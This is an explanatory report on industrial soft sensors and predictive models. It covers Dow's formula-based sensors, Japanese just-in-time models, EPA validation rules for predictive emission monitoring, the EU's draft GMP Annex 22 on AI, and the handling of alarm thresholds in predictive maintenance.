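A made-up example shows what Dow's engineers were worried about. Suppose a plant's vapour emissions, in kilograms an hour, depend on its production rate $r$, and its records cover rates from 8 to 12 tonnes an hour. A short formula and a neural network with a single S-shaped unit might give

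$$E_{\text{formula}}=0.5\,r^2,\qquad E_{\text{network}}=\frac{151}{1+e^{-0.305\,(r-12.3)}}$$

| Rate (tonnes an hour) | Short formula (kg an hour) | Neural network (kg an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 72 | 72 |
| 14 | 98 | 95 |
| 16 | 128 | 114 |
| 20 | 200 | 138 |

Between 8 and 12 tonnes, the two differ by at most a quarter of a kilogram. Above 12 tonnes the difference grows, because the network's estimate cannot exceed 151 kilograms.

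The table doesn't show which model is right at 16 tonnes. If emissions keep rising with the square of the rate, the network is 14 kilograms too low. If they level off for some physical reason, the network may be closer. Product purity has to level off because it can't pass 100 percent. A straight-line formula for purity could therefore produce an impossible estimate that an S-shaped unit would avoid.

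Kordon and three Dow engineers write in *Consider Robust Inferential Sensors* (Chemical Processing, 2014) that well-chosen formulas can perform reliably 20 to 25 percent outside the range of their data. In the example, 20 percent above the top of the range is 14.4 tonnes, where the two models differ by only about 5 percent. Larger networks can go wrong sooner. The engineers also warn that extrapolation "always is unreliable with any technique", and estimate that at least 30 percent of soft sensors in use have to handle conditions 20 percent outside their range, which is close to the limit they give for the formulas.

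Smits and Kordon's evidence comes from a plant's emissions of volatile organic compounds (carbon-based vapours such as solvents). They fitted a formula to 251 records and tested it on 108 others, chosen to extend 20 percent outside the range of the first set. The formula followed the measurements well there, and better than a neural network fitted to the same records. They show this in charts but give no error figures for the test.

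The 2007 tutorial appears to use the same data, though it puts the test records about 40 percent outside the range. It also includes a support vector machine, which Smits and Kordon leave out and which is about as hard to interpret as a neural network. The developers built it partly from a simple quadratic curve, and they call its extrapolation "impressive". That suggests the smooth curve helped outside the range, whether or not an engineer could interpret the model.

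### Does a readable formula show understanding?

The formula that Smits and Kordon selected for the emissions was

$$\mathrm{VOC}=8.0746+6.0157\times10^{-14}\;\mathrm{Rate}^{1.953}\times\mathrm{Hopper\ weight}\times(\mathrm{Vacuum}+\mathrm{Pellet\ water\ temperature})$$

(The application prints the exponent as 1953, presumably because of a lost decimal point.)

The last bracket adds a pressure to a temperature. No physical law has that form, and the estimates would change if the plant switched its thermometers from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The formula summarises a pattern in the records, just as a neural network does. Process engineers can very often find a physical interpretation for such formulas, which Kordon, Castillo and colleagues count as an advantage. It is also a risk, because an experienced engineer can probably think of a reason for almost any short formula, including one that fits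 the records by chance.

A readable formula is much easier to check than a neural network. An engineer can work out on paper that 10 percent more throughput raises the variable part of the emissions estimate by about 20 percent, and ask whether that is plausible. The engineer can also see that increasing any factor raises the estimate and that the formula can never divide by zero. Engineers can test a neural network by changing its inputs one at a time, but they learn only about the combinations they try.

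Symbolic regression is the general name for searching for formulas in data. *Shared Symbolic Backbones for Physically Consistent Multi-Output Symbolic Regression* (2026) says its benefit in process engineering is an equation that people can inspect, simplify and check against what they know. *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) says a formula may extrapolate well if it is close to the true relationship, but can "fail dramatically" if its form is wrong. Dow's engineers therefore had good reasons to prefer formulas for checking and maintenance, but a formula's readability is not evidence that it describes how the plant works.

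### What Japanese engineers used

Japanese companies mostly used even simpler models. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, report a 2009 survey that found 439 soft sensors at chemical and petroleum companies, 331 of them for distillation. Of the 439, 293 used ordinary multiple regression and 93 used partial least squares, a form of linear regression that copes with readings that rise and fall together. Only three were neural networks, all in polymerisation plants.

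According to Kano's *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology* (2023), many Japanese companies adopted neural networks for soft sensors in the 1990s, but most of those soft sensors disappeared. Kano gives two reasons. Plants have to stay within narrow operating conditions to make good products, and a linear model is accurate enough in that range. It is also a nuisance to rebuild a complicated nonlinear model whenever the plant changes.

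Smits and Kordon, by contrast, wrote that linear regression has limited use because most industrial processes are nonlinear. The applications may explain the difference. Three-quarters of the Japanese sensors were on distillation columns, while Dow's published examples include emissions and polymer plants, where a linear model is less likely to be enough.

Survey respondents also named problems with soft sensors. The most common answer, at 29 percent, was loss of accuracy as process characteristics change. The time and cost of gathering data came next at 22 percent. The work of building the model accounted for 14 percent, and difficulty in judging a sensor's reliability for 7 percent.

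Unreadable models are not among the problems, but about nine in ten of these sensors were already linear equations, which engineers can read. Japanese engineers did object to black boxes in other applications. Kano and Ogawa write that engineers and operators felt "a vague distrust" of self-tuning controllers, which adjust their own settings. They add that these controllers were no better than simpler methods, so the plants lost little by distrusting them.

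Upkeep is the complaint that Dow and the Japanese companies share. The two groups worked separately and ended up with different models, so it is probably the best supported of Dow's reasons. Formulas still need some upkeep. Kordon and the Dow engineers recommend refitting the constants once a quarter or whenever the estimates get worse, and building a new model after a major change to the plant.

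### Keeping up with a changing plant

Soft sensors lose accuracy because the plant stops behaving as it did in the data used to build them. Catalysts lose activity and scale builds up inside equipment gradually, while replacing the catalyst or cleaning the equipment changes the process abruptly. In its slides, the Funatsu Laboratory distinguishes a shift in the values from a change in slope. Engineers commonly correct a soft sensor by moving its output towards the latest laboratory result, which fixes a constant offset but not a changed slope. If a one-degree change in temperature now changes the impurity level by twice as much as before, the estimate goes wrong again as soon as the temperature moves.

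Recursive models are refitted after each laboratory result, with more weight on newer results. They follow slow changes well but lag behind abrupt ones. After weeks of steady running, they can lose accuracy for other operating conditions, and a faulty sample can corrupt them.

Showa Denko's plant at Oita in Japan had this last problem on a column that separates gasoline. Its laboratory measured the aromatics (benzene and related compounds) in the gasoline about once a day. In a test on 300 days of records, Kano and Ogawa found that a recursive model's estimates were consistently off after about day 100, when a compressor's pressure changed.

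The alternative they tested was a just-in-time model, which reduced the typical error from 1.33 to 0.90. Such a model keeps a database of past cases and fits a new equation for every estimate, relying most on the cases that resemble the present one. Kim (2014), in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*, a doctoral thesis, gives the weights for a later version as

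$$\omega_n=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_n}{\sigma_d\,\varphi}\right)$$

Here $d_n$ is the distance between the current readings and past case $n$, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of those distances, and $\varphi$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. At Oita, $\varphi$ was 0.5, so a past case identical to the present one had a weight of 1, a case one standard deviation away had 0.14, and a case two standard deviations away had 0.02. After a sudden change, the model can immediately use old cases from similar conditions, if the database has any. Showa Denko's database held the 30 newest samples and 395 permanent ones from a full year of operation.

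The company connected this soft sensor to its MPC, so the controller acted on the estimates in closed loop. Its previous sensor, which used ordinary partial least squares, was not accurate enough, so the company ran its cracking furnace hotter than necessary to stay above the lower limit on aromatics. With the new sensor, the typical error fell by 30 percent, the plant ran closer to the limit, and operating costs fell by about 0.6 percent. Kim compares May and June 2011 with October and November, so differences in season or feed may explain part of the gain.

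The track record since then is more convincing. Kim reports more than two years of stable operation, and Kano wrote in 2023 that several just-in-time soft sensors built at a petrochemical plant in that period were still running. The Oita model also weakens the case that engineers need a fixed, readable formula before they will close the loop, because it used a different equation for every estimate. Each equation was linear, though, and an engineer could look up which past cases it relied on.

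### Checking whether the sensor is still valid

When an estimate disagrees with the next laboratory or analyser result, plant staff usually blame the soft sensor, but Kano and Ogawa point out that a blocked sampling line can make the analyser wrong instead. The comparison also comes too late to prevent the first error.

Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues (2004) developed a check that works between samples, described in *Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Industrial Ethylene Fractionator*. Their soft sensor estimated the impurity in ethylene very well, except in conditions that had never occurred in the plant, so they added a monitor that uses two statistics. $T^2$ measures how far the readings are from their usual centre, and $Q$ measures how far they depart from their usual relationships with each other. On the methanol column, acetone in the feed could cool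 the top without the higher reflux that normally goes with a cool top, so $Q$ might rise and warn the operator not to rely on the purity estimate.

The monitor also helps engineers decide whether the analyser or the soft sensor is wrong. If the two disagree while the process readings look familiar, an analyser fault becomes more likely. Kamohara and colleagues based simple rules for checking the analyser on this idea, and they report that the whole system worked in the plant.

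Dow's engineers used disagreement between models for the same purpose. They estimated the same quantity with several formulas and treated a wide spread between the estimates as a warning. Kordon and colleagues used a set of neural networks in their tutorial to show that models tend to agree where there are data and disagree where there are none, so neural networks can also provide a built-in warning.

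Neither $Q$ nor disagreement between models can detect every kind of drift. If an ageing catalyst changes the product but leaves the temperatures and flows in their usual pattern, the models may all make the same error. Only a laboratory sample would reveal it, so plants need laboratory samples as well as these two checks. In *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, Kano and Fujiwara (2013) still listed reliability among the main practical issues, along with process changes and differences between individual pieces of equipment. A decade later, Kano wrote that doubts about reliability stop many plants from using their soft sensors for control.

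### Deep learning and the old complaints

Many researchers have returned to neural networks. *A Text-Based Knowledge-Embedded Soft Sensing Modeling Approach for General Industrial Process Tasks* (2025) calls deep learning the mainstream approach to soft sensor modelling. Published evidence that plants use deep networks is much scarcer, as the survey by Lawrence and colleagues found for the years up to 2023. Funatsu, in *Full-Scaled Application of Soft Sensors for Practical Use and Process Informatics*, describes soft sensors in general as in practical use in a wide range of fields, and *Taming the Lion*, a Dow conference talk from 2019, says they are widely used in the company's plants. Neither source is evidence that deep learning is responsible for this wide use.

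Retraining is still a burden. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), which proposes a deep soft sensor, suggests retraining daily or weekly when a process drifts slowly, or whenever errors stay above a set limit. Dow recommends refitting its formulas far less often, once a quarter. Software can now do much of the retraining, but producing the laboratory results it needs is harder to automate. A plant that takes one sample a day has seven new results after a week, and the 2025 paper lists learning from few examples among the unsolved weaknesses of deep soft sensors.

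*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) notes that soft sensors drift even after engineers have validated them, and that new sampling, analysis and retraining can take hours or days. In the meantime, biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules. The paper proposes keeping the existing soft sensor and adding a large language model that reads shift logs and maintenance records to identify what kind of change probably caused the error. An engineer investigating a bad estimate would check the same records, because a note that someone replaced a flow meter may explain the error better than any statistic. The method still needs tests in longer closed-loop production.

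## Emission monitoring and medicine manufacturing under regulation

Dow and the Japanese companies mostly decided for themselves when a soft sensor was good enough. Where a model's output concerns air pollution or the safety of medicines, a regulator may set the standard instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets companies report emissions from a model as long as its estimates keep agreeing with reference measurements. The European Union's draft rules for AI in medicine factories would also require companies to examine the reasons for a model's outputs. Japan's guidelines on AI reliability in plants are voluntary.

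### A model in place of a gas analyser

A power plant has to show that its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) stay within a legal limit, usually with a gas analyser that samples the stack continuously. A predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS) is a soft sensor that instead calculates emissions from process readings such as fuel flow. It can be cheaper to install and run than an analyser.

Arkansas set the first requirements for predictive emission monitoring systems (PEMS) in a permit for a chemical plant called Arkansas Eastman, according to Reinermann and Keeler (1995) in *Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems*. The plant used a neural network to monitor a gas-fired boiler. Texas then adapted the rules of the federal Acid Rain Program, but its regulators considered the 30-day test impractical and cut it to two or three days. The EPA later made a similar compromise, explaining in *Performance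 Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) that an evaluation as long as the Acid Rain Program's would make PEMS uneconomic for ordinary compliance.

The current text, EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023), applies to any kind of model, though one with fewer than three inputs needs special permission. A company must make the training data available if it fitted its model by regression, or state its assumptions if it used physical principles. The specification doesn't require the model itself to be interpretable, so a neural network has to pass the same test as a one-line formula.

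The company must finish training the model before the test begins, so that the test measurements can't influence it. Testers run the plant at low, middle and high load and measure the stack gas with an approved reference method for at least 21 minutes per run. A predictive emission monitoring system (PEMS) needs nine runs at each load if it demonstrates continual compliance with a limit, or three if it only reports excess emissions.

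### Working out relative accuracy

For each run, the testers take the difference between the reference measurement and the model's estimate. From these differences they calculate the relative accuracy, which is really a measure of error, so lower is better:

$$RA=\frac{|\bar d|+|cc|}{\overline{RM}}\times 100\%,\qquad cc=t_{0.025}\,\frac{S_d}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\overline{RM}$ is the average reference measurement, $S_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ is the number of runs, and $t_{0.025}$ is a value from a statistical table. The confidence coefficient, $cc$, counts against the model when the differences scatter widely, because over a few runs they could average out to a small difference by luck.

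Suppose nine runs at middle load give these NOx readings in parts per million (ppm):

| Run | Reference | PEMS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 114 | 4 |
| 2 | 121 | 119 | 2 |
| 3 | 125 | 119 | 6 |
| 4 | 120 | 117 | 3 |
| 5 | 117 | 112 | 5 |
| 6 | 122 | 118 | 4 |
| 7 | 119 | 118 | 1 |
| 8 | 123 | 116 | 7 |
| 9 | 115 | 111 | 4 |

The differences average 4 ppm, with a standard deviation of 1.87 ppm. For nine runs $t_{0.025}$ is 2.306, so $cc$ is 2.306 × 1.87 ÷ 3, or 1.44 ppm. The reference measurements average 120 ppm, so the relative accuracy is (4 + 1.44) ÷ 120, or 4.5 percent.

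The limit is 10 percent for readings above 100 ppm, so this PEMS passes. (Between 10 and 100 ppm the limit is 20 percent, and below 10 ppm the average difference must not exceed 2 ppm.) If the differences had the same average but a standard deviation of 12 ppm, $cc$ would be 9.2 and the relative accuracy 11 percent, so the PEMS would fail.

A PEMS used for continual compliance has to pass three more tests. The first checks for bias. In the example, the average difference of 4 ppm is larger than $cc$, so it is unlikely to be due to chance and the model probably reads low. The company would have to multiply its future estimates by a correction factor. The second compares how much the estimates and the measurements vary at each load. The third requires a correlation of at least 0.8 between them across all loads. A model that always gave 116 ppm could not pass the correlation test, although its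 relative accuracy on these nine runs would be 5.3 percent.

The formula is more lenient when emissions are low. If they average less than half the legal limit, the limit replaces the reference average in the denominator. With a limit of 300 ppm, the readings in the table would give a relative accuracy of 1.8 percent.

Companies complained that the 10 percent limit was twice as strict as the one for gas analysers doing the same job. The EPA replied that the analysers' limit dated from the 1970s, and that records from working predictive emission monitoring systems (PEMS) showed that an overwhelming majority could repeatedly meet the 10 percent limit.

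### Audits, sensor checks and the operating envelope

After certification, the company has to repeat the comparison every quarter. Three times a year it can do a short audit of three half-hour measurements, for which it may use a portable analyser. Once a year it does a full test of at least nine runs. Together, these checks can involve less than eight hours of direct comparison a year.

Some companies asked the EPA to drop the quarterly audits of predictive emission monitoring systems (PEMS), and one thought PEMS were inherently reliable. The agency answered that nobody had presented data to support this. It did agree to require only one short audit, in the middle of the second year, if a PEMS passes every audit and test in its first year and then its next annual test. If the PEMS fails that short audit or a later annual test, the quarterly audits resume.

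For the rest of the year, the evidence comes from checks on the model's inputs. The company has to check every sensor at least daily, for example by comparing duplicate sensors or using a second model to check the readings against each other. *Predictive Emissions Monitoring System (PEMS) for a Paper Mill Power Boiler* (Briggs, Stapper and Crow, 1997) describes a neural network that screened each signal for drift or failure before another model calculated the emissions.

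The company also has to define an operating envelope, meaning a minimum and maximum for each input. Estimates from outside the envelope don't count as evidence of compliance, even if every sensor is working. This makes something like the training range a legal boundary. A company that certified its PEMS at 80 to 100 percent of load and now wants to run at 50 percent has to test it again. It also has to retest if a turbine ages enough to change its emissions significantly, or if the PEMS fails an audit.

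This boundary doesn't exclude a new combination of readings if each reading is within its own limits, as in the acetone example. Cross-checking the inputs against each other might detect such a combination, but the EPA also accepts checks of one sensor at a time.

### Dow's NOx models

Dow, an early user of PEMS, installed one in the early 1990s on a 100-megawatt gas turbine at Freeport, Texas. It used 17 inputs chosen from 184 process variables. Its relative accuracy was 2 percent at low load, 3 percent at medium load and 4 percent at high load, when the limit was still 20 percent. It passed all five of its tests in about two years.

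In 2004, Dow had to replace a vendor-installed monitoring system and found that building its own would cost much less. In *Successful Industrial Application of Robust Inferential Sensors for NOx Emissions Monitoring*, Stefanov, Chiang and colleagues compared partial least squares with genetic programming and chose the genetic programming formulas because they performed better. The formulas are not neural networks, which Dow's engineers had by then turned away from because of their upkeep and their behaviour outside the training range.

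Stefanov and colleagues report four years of compliance with EPA requirements by 2008. That is a good record, but it is little evidence that Dow's formulas would meet the present standard, Performance Specification 16. That standard took effect in April 2009 and covers only systems installed after that. Companies told the EPA that the agency had approved earlier systems under a 20 percent limit. Stefanov and colleagues give no error figures that would show whether Dow's formulas could have met a 10 percent limit.

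Dow also added backups for the inputs, so that the soft sensor keeps running when some inputs fail. Under the current rule, a company needs the EPA's approval before it reports emissions calculated from substitute readings. This seems sensible, since a substitute reading may itself be an estimate, and an error in it would affect the reported emissions.

### The status and scope of Annex 22

Inspectors judge medicine factories in the EU against guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). On 7 July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a new part of the guidelines about artificial intelligence. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported that an inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) developed the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates.

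The EU has not yet adopted the annex. In notes from a February meeting, EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 public comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. By June it expected to publish in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026). In early November 2026 the only public version was still the consultation draft, so every requirement described here could change.

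PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models trained on data in "critical" applications, which it defines as those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example would be a camera system that rejects cracked vials. Under the draft, companies should use only static models, whose parameters no longer change, and these must always give the same output for the same input. A neural network with fixed weights meets both conditions, so the draft would not stop a factory from using one. However, companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications.

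A good argument for static models is that a test result describes the model as it was on the day of the test, and a model that has kept learning since may perform differently. But a frozen model is also more likely to drift. The just-in-time soft sensor at Oita coped with drift by using fresh laboratory samples. Under the draft, a medicine factory could not use a similar model for a critical task. It would have to retrain a static model from time to time, and each time either retest it or justify not doing so.

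### Test data and acceptance criteria

The draft explains how to keep test data separate from training data in far more detail than the EPA's rule does. Companies can collect the test data after training is finished or set them aside before it starts. If they set the data aside, the developers must never have had access to them. The company should log who opens the test data and how many times it uses them. If a small company can't separate its staff completely, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

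The number of times a test set is used matters because developers can overfit to it without training on it. If they try 50 versions of a model on the same test images and keep the best, part of its advantage will be luck. The EPA's testers avoid most of this problem by taking new measurements for each test.

An expert on the process has to set the acceptance criteria before the test. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. If human inspectors catch 92 percent of cracked vials, the camera system must catch at least 92 percent too. The test also has to include enough vials to show whether it does. A model that catches 46 of 50 cracked vials scores 92 percent, but its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent. With 920 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 90 to 94 percent. The draft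 also has companies divide the data into subgroups, such as types of defect or manufacturing sites, which requires much more data because each subgroup needs enough examples of its own.

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) accepted the principle of independent test data but wanted the EMA to delete nearly all the detail, because companies may find it very difficult to apply. It also objected that testing the "full sample space" of a model's intended use could be read as requiring tests of every possible input. Clearer wording would easily resolve that problem. The objection to the detail is less convincing, because almost every company would say its test data were independent, and an inspector needs something like an access log to check.

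### Agreement and reasons

Under the draft, a company testing a model for a critical application should record which features of the data contributed to each decision. It might use a heat map that marks the important parts of an image, or a method such as SHAP or LIME that calculates the importance of each feature. Someone has to review these features before the company approves the test results.

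Such a review can find faults that a test of accuracy misses. Suppose a factory photographed all its cracked vials under one lamp and all its good vials under another. A model could learn to recognise the lamp and still get a perfect score, because the test photographs were lit the same way. A heat map would show that the model was basing its decisions on the background of the picture.

In Lee and See's terms, the EPA relies mainly on performance, and the European draft adds process. The difference probably has a practical cause. An emissions tester can check a model on almost any day by putting a probe in the stack. A medicine factory may see a particular defect only a few times a year, and some quality tests destroy the product, so it is harder to check a model against measurements and more valuable to know the reasons for its output.

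Explanations are also harder to judge than accuracy. A relative accuracy of 11 percent is a failure no matter who calculates it, but the draft has no equivalent standard for an explanation. An expert may find a plausible explanation for almost any list of features, as with Dow's short formulas.

The draft also has companies log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable, and consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. This helps with borderline cases, but a model can be confidently wrong about something unlike its training data, so companies would also have to monitor whether the inputs are still within the range they tested. The EPA goes further and disregards any estimate from outside the envelope, whereas the draft doesn't specify what should happen to the outputs in that case.

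### Human review in exchange for less testing

If a person makes the final decision with the model's help, the draft allows a company to test the model less. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes how such review can fail. A European drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are incidents where production departs from its procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as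 medium or low risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and gave incidents lower ratings when those words were missing, including some that should have been rated high risk.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the mechanism is plausible. The quality team was already reviewing every output, but one at a time, and the error was visible only across many outputs. Testing the tool separately on each site's data would probably have helped, as would monitoring its inputs. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

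ISPE has a different objection to reviewing every output. It argues that the burden may discourage companies from using machine learning, and that software could instead flag anomalies for experts to examine. Bhandari's case gives some support to this approach, provided the software looks at trends as well as single outputs.

### The dispute over excluded models

Industry's main objection is to the draft's exclusion of certain models from critical applications. ISPE wants companies to be allowed to use continually learning models, and even large language models, if a risk assessment justifies them. It also criticises the division of all applications into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees and the draft does not define "direct impact". The Finnish research consortium LifeFactFuture made a similar complaint about blanket bans in *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines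 Agency regarding Annex 22*.

The EMA has taken the objection seriously but has not yet accepted it. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, discussed it in the interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026). He said the drafting group would decide whether the text could shift its focus from the type of model to its impact on patients and products, and how companies could reduce the risks.

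The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions the agency sent to experts, including "How could we accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models in Annex 22?" The agency also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. These questions suggest that it may relax the exclusion but keep part of it.

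Lifting the exclusion might change less than either side expects. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that language models would still conflict with the draft's other requirements. A company that buys a language model usually doesn't know what data it was trained on, so the company can't prove that its test data are independent of the training data. The model's account of its own reasoning may be a rationalisation, and its probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true. These problems are all less severe for a continually learning soft sensor with a few dozen inputs, so a risk-based rule would probably help such sensors more than language models.

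## Predicting corrosion and equipment failure

A predictive maintenance model is harder to check than an emissions model because engineers try to prevent the failures it predicts. Maintenance staff usually decide whether to act on its warnings, so its benefit also depends on their decisions.

### Corrosion and early-warning systems in Japan

Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes (2021) describes several maintenance systems in its *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples*. The council lists each system as a model fitted to past examples but does not specify whether it is a neural network. In most cases, the developers separated errors that could cause an accident from errors that only waste money.

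Corrosion thins pipe walls, sometimes quickly and between periodic measurements. Yokogawa's model estimates a pipe's wall thickness from the pipe's material, its contents, and their flow and pressure. A second model forecasts the thickness 30 days ahead. A maintenance engineer uses the estimate and other sensor data to decide whether someone should measure the pipe.

Overestimating a pipe's wall thickness is the dangerous error, because the engineer may then leave a thin pipe in service. Underestimating it leads only to an unnecessary measurement or an early replacement. If a pipe needs 5 millimetres of wall and the model can overestimate by 0.8, engineers should measure the pipe once the estimate falls to 5.8. Yokogawa presents the model as a way to catch rapid corrosion between periodic inspections, which implies that the inspections continue. Patrols also look for leaks.

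Mitsubishi Chemical and the electronics company NEC built a classifier for photographs of the places where pipes rest on beams. It grades each place A (needs a response), B (needs follow-up) or C (no problem). An engineer looks at the photographs of corroded places and decides whether someone should inspect them on site. Grading an A or B as C is dangerous, and photographs taken under different conditions could cause that mistake. The opposite mistake wastes an inspection. The old patrols continue, to catch corrosion that the classifier misses. They matter most for grade C, since a plant may decide that nobody needs to check those photographs.

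The engineering company Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil developed an early-warning system that predicts what a sensor should read under the current operating conditions. A growing gap between the prediction and the reading presumably signals an abnormality. The system shows the operator which part of the plant is affected, and the operator decides whether to change the operation or have equipment checked and repaired. Missing an abnormality is dangerous, but false alarms waste operators' and inspectors' time. The plant's existing alarms and shutdown system still work independently of it, though the companies expect operators to patrol less often.

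Whether an error is dangerous or merely wasteful depends on the equipment. The Liaison Council lists several safety requirements for a corrosion model from the engineering company JGC, but none for a Yokogawa model that detects worn-out catalyst. It requires only that the Yokogawa model's judgement be correct and early enough to plan the maintenance. JGC keeps its older corrosion calculation as a check on its model, and wants few enough alerts that staff don't spend too much time on them.

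The council gives no error rates to show whether the systems met these requirements. For JGC's model, even the required warning time is left blank. The examples are therefore good evidence of what companies wanted before relying on a model, but not of how reliable the models were.

### Why engineers come to ignore alarms

Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, of which 10 will fail this month. A model catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 healthy ones, or about 50. It raises about 59 alarms, of which 9 are real. With $p$ for the share of pumps that will fail, $s$ for the share of failures that the model catches and $f$ for the share of healthy pumps that it flags, the probability that an alarm is real is

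$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}=\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.15$$

Most of the model's alarms are false, even though it catches 90 percent of failures and clears 95 percent of healthy pumps. Healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so the 5 percent of healthy pumps it wrongly flags outnumber the failing pumps it catches. Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one operation where about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

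A flagged pump has a 15 percent chance of failing this month, compared with about 0.1 percent for an unflagged one, so the alarms are useful even though most are false. But an engineer who inspects the first five flagged pumps has about a 42 percent chance of finding nothing wrong with any of them, and after a few weeks like that may understandably start leaving alarms until later.

Figures from working plants are similar. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, report that less than 20 percent of the alarms from monitoring systems for rotating machinery are considered informative. Those systems mostly use fixed limits that analysts set for each component, so uninformative alarms were a problem before machine learning.

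### Choosing the threshold

Most models calculate a risk score, and engineers choose the score at which an alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more failures but flags more healthy pumps. The table uses made-up figures to compare three thresholds for the same 1,000 pumps. In this example, an inspection costs €500, engineers inspect every flagged pump, and an inspection always prevents the failure.

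| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Cost if a missed failure costs €5,000 | Cost if it costs €50,000 | Cost if it costs €500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 10 | €23,500 | €158,500 | €1,508,500 |
| Middle | 9 | 50 | €34,500 | €79,500 | €529,500 |
| Low | 10 | 198 | €104,000 | €104,000 | €104,000 |

The high threshold is cheapest for a pump with a standby, and the low one is cheapest for a pump whose failure could start a fire. In general, an inspection is worthwhile if the probability of failure times the cost of the failure exceeds the cost of the inspection. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one takes 149 more inspections, or about €75,000, to catch one more failure. That is well worth it if a failure costs €500,000, but not if it costs €50,000.

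The calculation changes if the maintenance crew can't inspect every flagged pump. Suppose the crew can inspect only 60 a month and picks them at random. With the middle threshold, it can inspect every flagged pump and catch nine failures. With the low threshold, it can inspect only 60 of the 208 flagged pumps and catches about three failures. The low threshold would then let more pumps fail even though it flags more of them, unless the model also ranks its alarms by urgency.

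A study of Scania trucks shows how far a scoring formula can lower the threshold for a warning. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, 2026) used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network. The penalty was 7 to 10 points for flagging a healthy truck and 200 to 500 for passing a failing truck as healthy. On the test data, the model flagged 128 of the 142 trucks that were close to failure, but it also flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy ones, so only about 4 percent of its warnings were correct.

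By this scoring, the model incurred 37,733 penalty points, fewer than two neural networks from other studies, which incurred 39,123 and 47,612. But marking every truck as about to fail, which requires no model, would have incurred 49,671, so the best model reduced the penalty by only about a quarter. It would be hard to persuade a workshop to act on such warnings, whatever the score.

### What maintenance staff ask for

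Golightly, Kefalidou and Sharples (2017), in *A cross-sector analysis of human and organisational factors*, interviewed 13 experts, most of whom had designed, supplied or run predictive maintenance systems in industries such as railways, manufacturing and nuclear power. They described users who distrusted "black box" systems and eventually rejected them, partly for practical reasons. Staff at a plant with black boxes from several suppliers can't always tell whether the warnings are comparable, and a threshold chosen for one industry may be wrong for another. One interviewee said "it is a black box for a reason", meaning that opacity can also hide faults in the product.

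A simple display, such as a green light, hides the uncertainty behind it and can make people trust a system too much. The interviewees preferred displays that show how a machine departs from its normal behaviour and how the patterns in its data relate to each other, but they didn't want screens full of raw data.

In industries new to prediction, companies had to run the model alongside their existing maintenance, sometimes for several years. Golightly and colleagues give the example of a system that might take five years to prove its worth while the maintenance budget is set every 12 months. Meanwhile, people who understood these systems changed jobs, and some companies stopped using a system because nobody left knew how to use or support it.

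More recently, Löwenmark and colleagues interviewed analysts at two large process companies in northern Sweden and an international equipment supplier. The analysts wanted fewer false alarms, especially from faulty cables and sensors. They also wanted an estimate of each fault's severity, help finding similar past cases, and explanations in a simple interface. They considered the severity estimate the most valuable improvement, which makes sense when most alarms need no action.

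The researchers built a large language model assistant for a paper machine. It finds past vibration signals that resemble the current one and retrieves the notes that analysts wrote at the time. In one example, an analyst had noted a weak sign of bearing damage on a roller and decided to keep watch. A signal from the roller 17 days later most resembled one recorded on a drying cylinder 11 days before someone ordered a new bearing for that cylinder. The roller's signal from one day earlier matched one recorded before a note that a sensor needed replacing. Seeing both past cases gives an analyst a reason to look more closely, which an alarm alone would not. The tests are preliminary, and one experienced analyst helped the researchers evaluate them.

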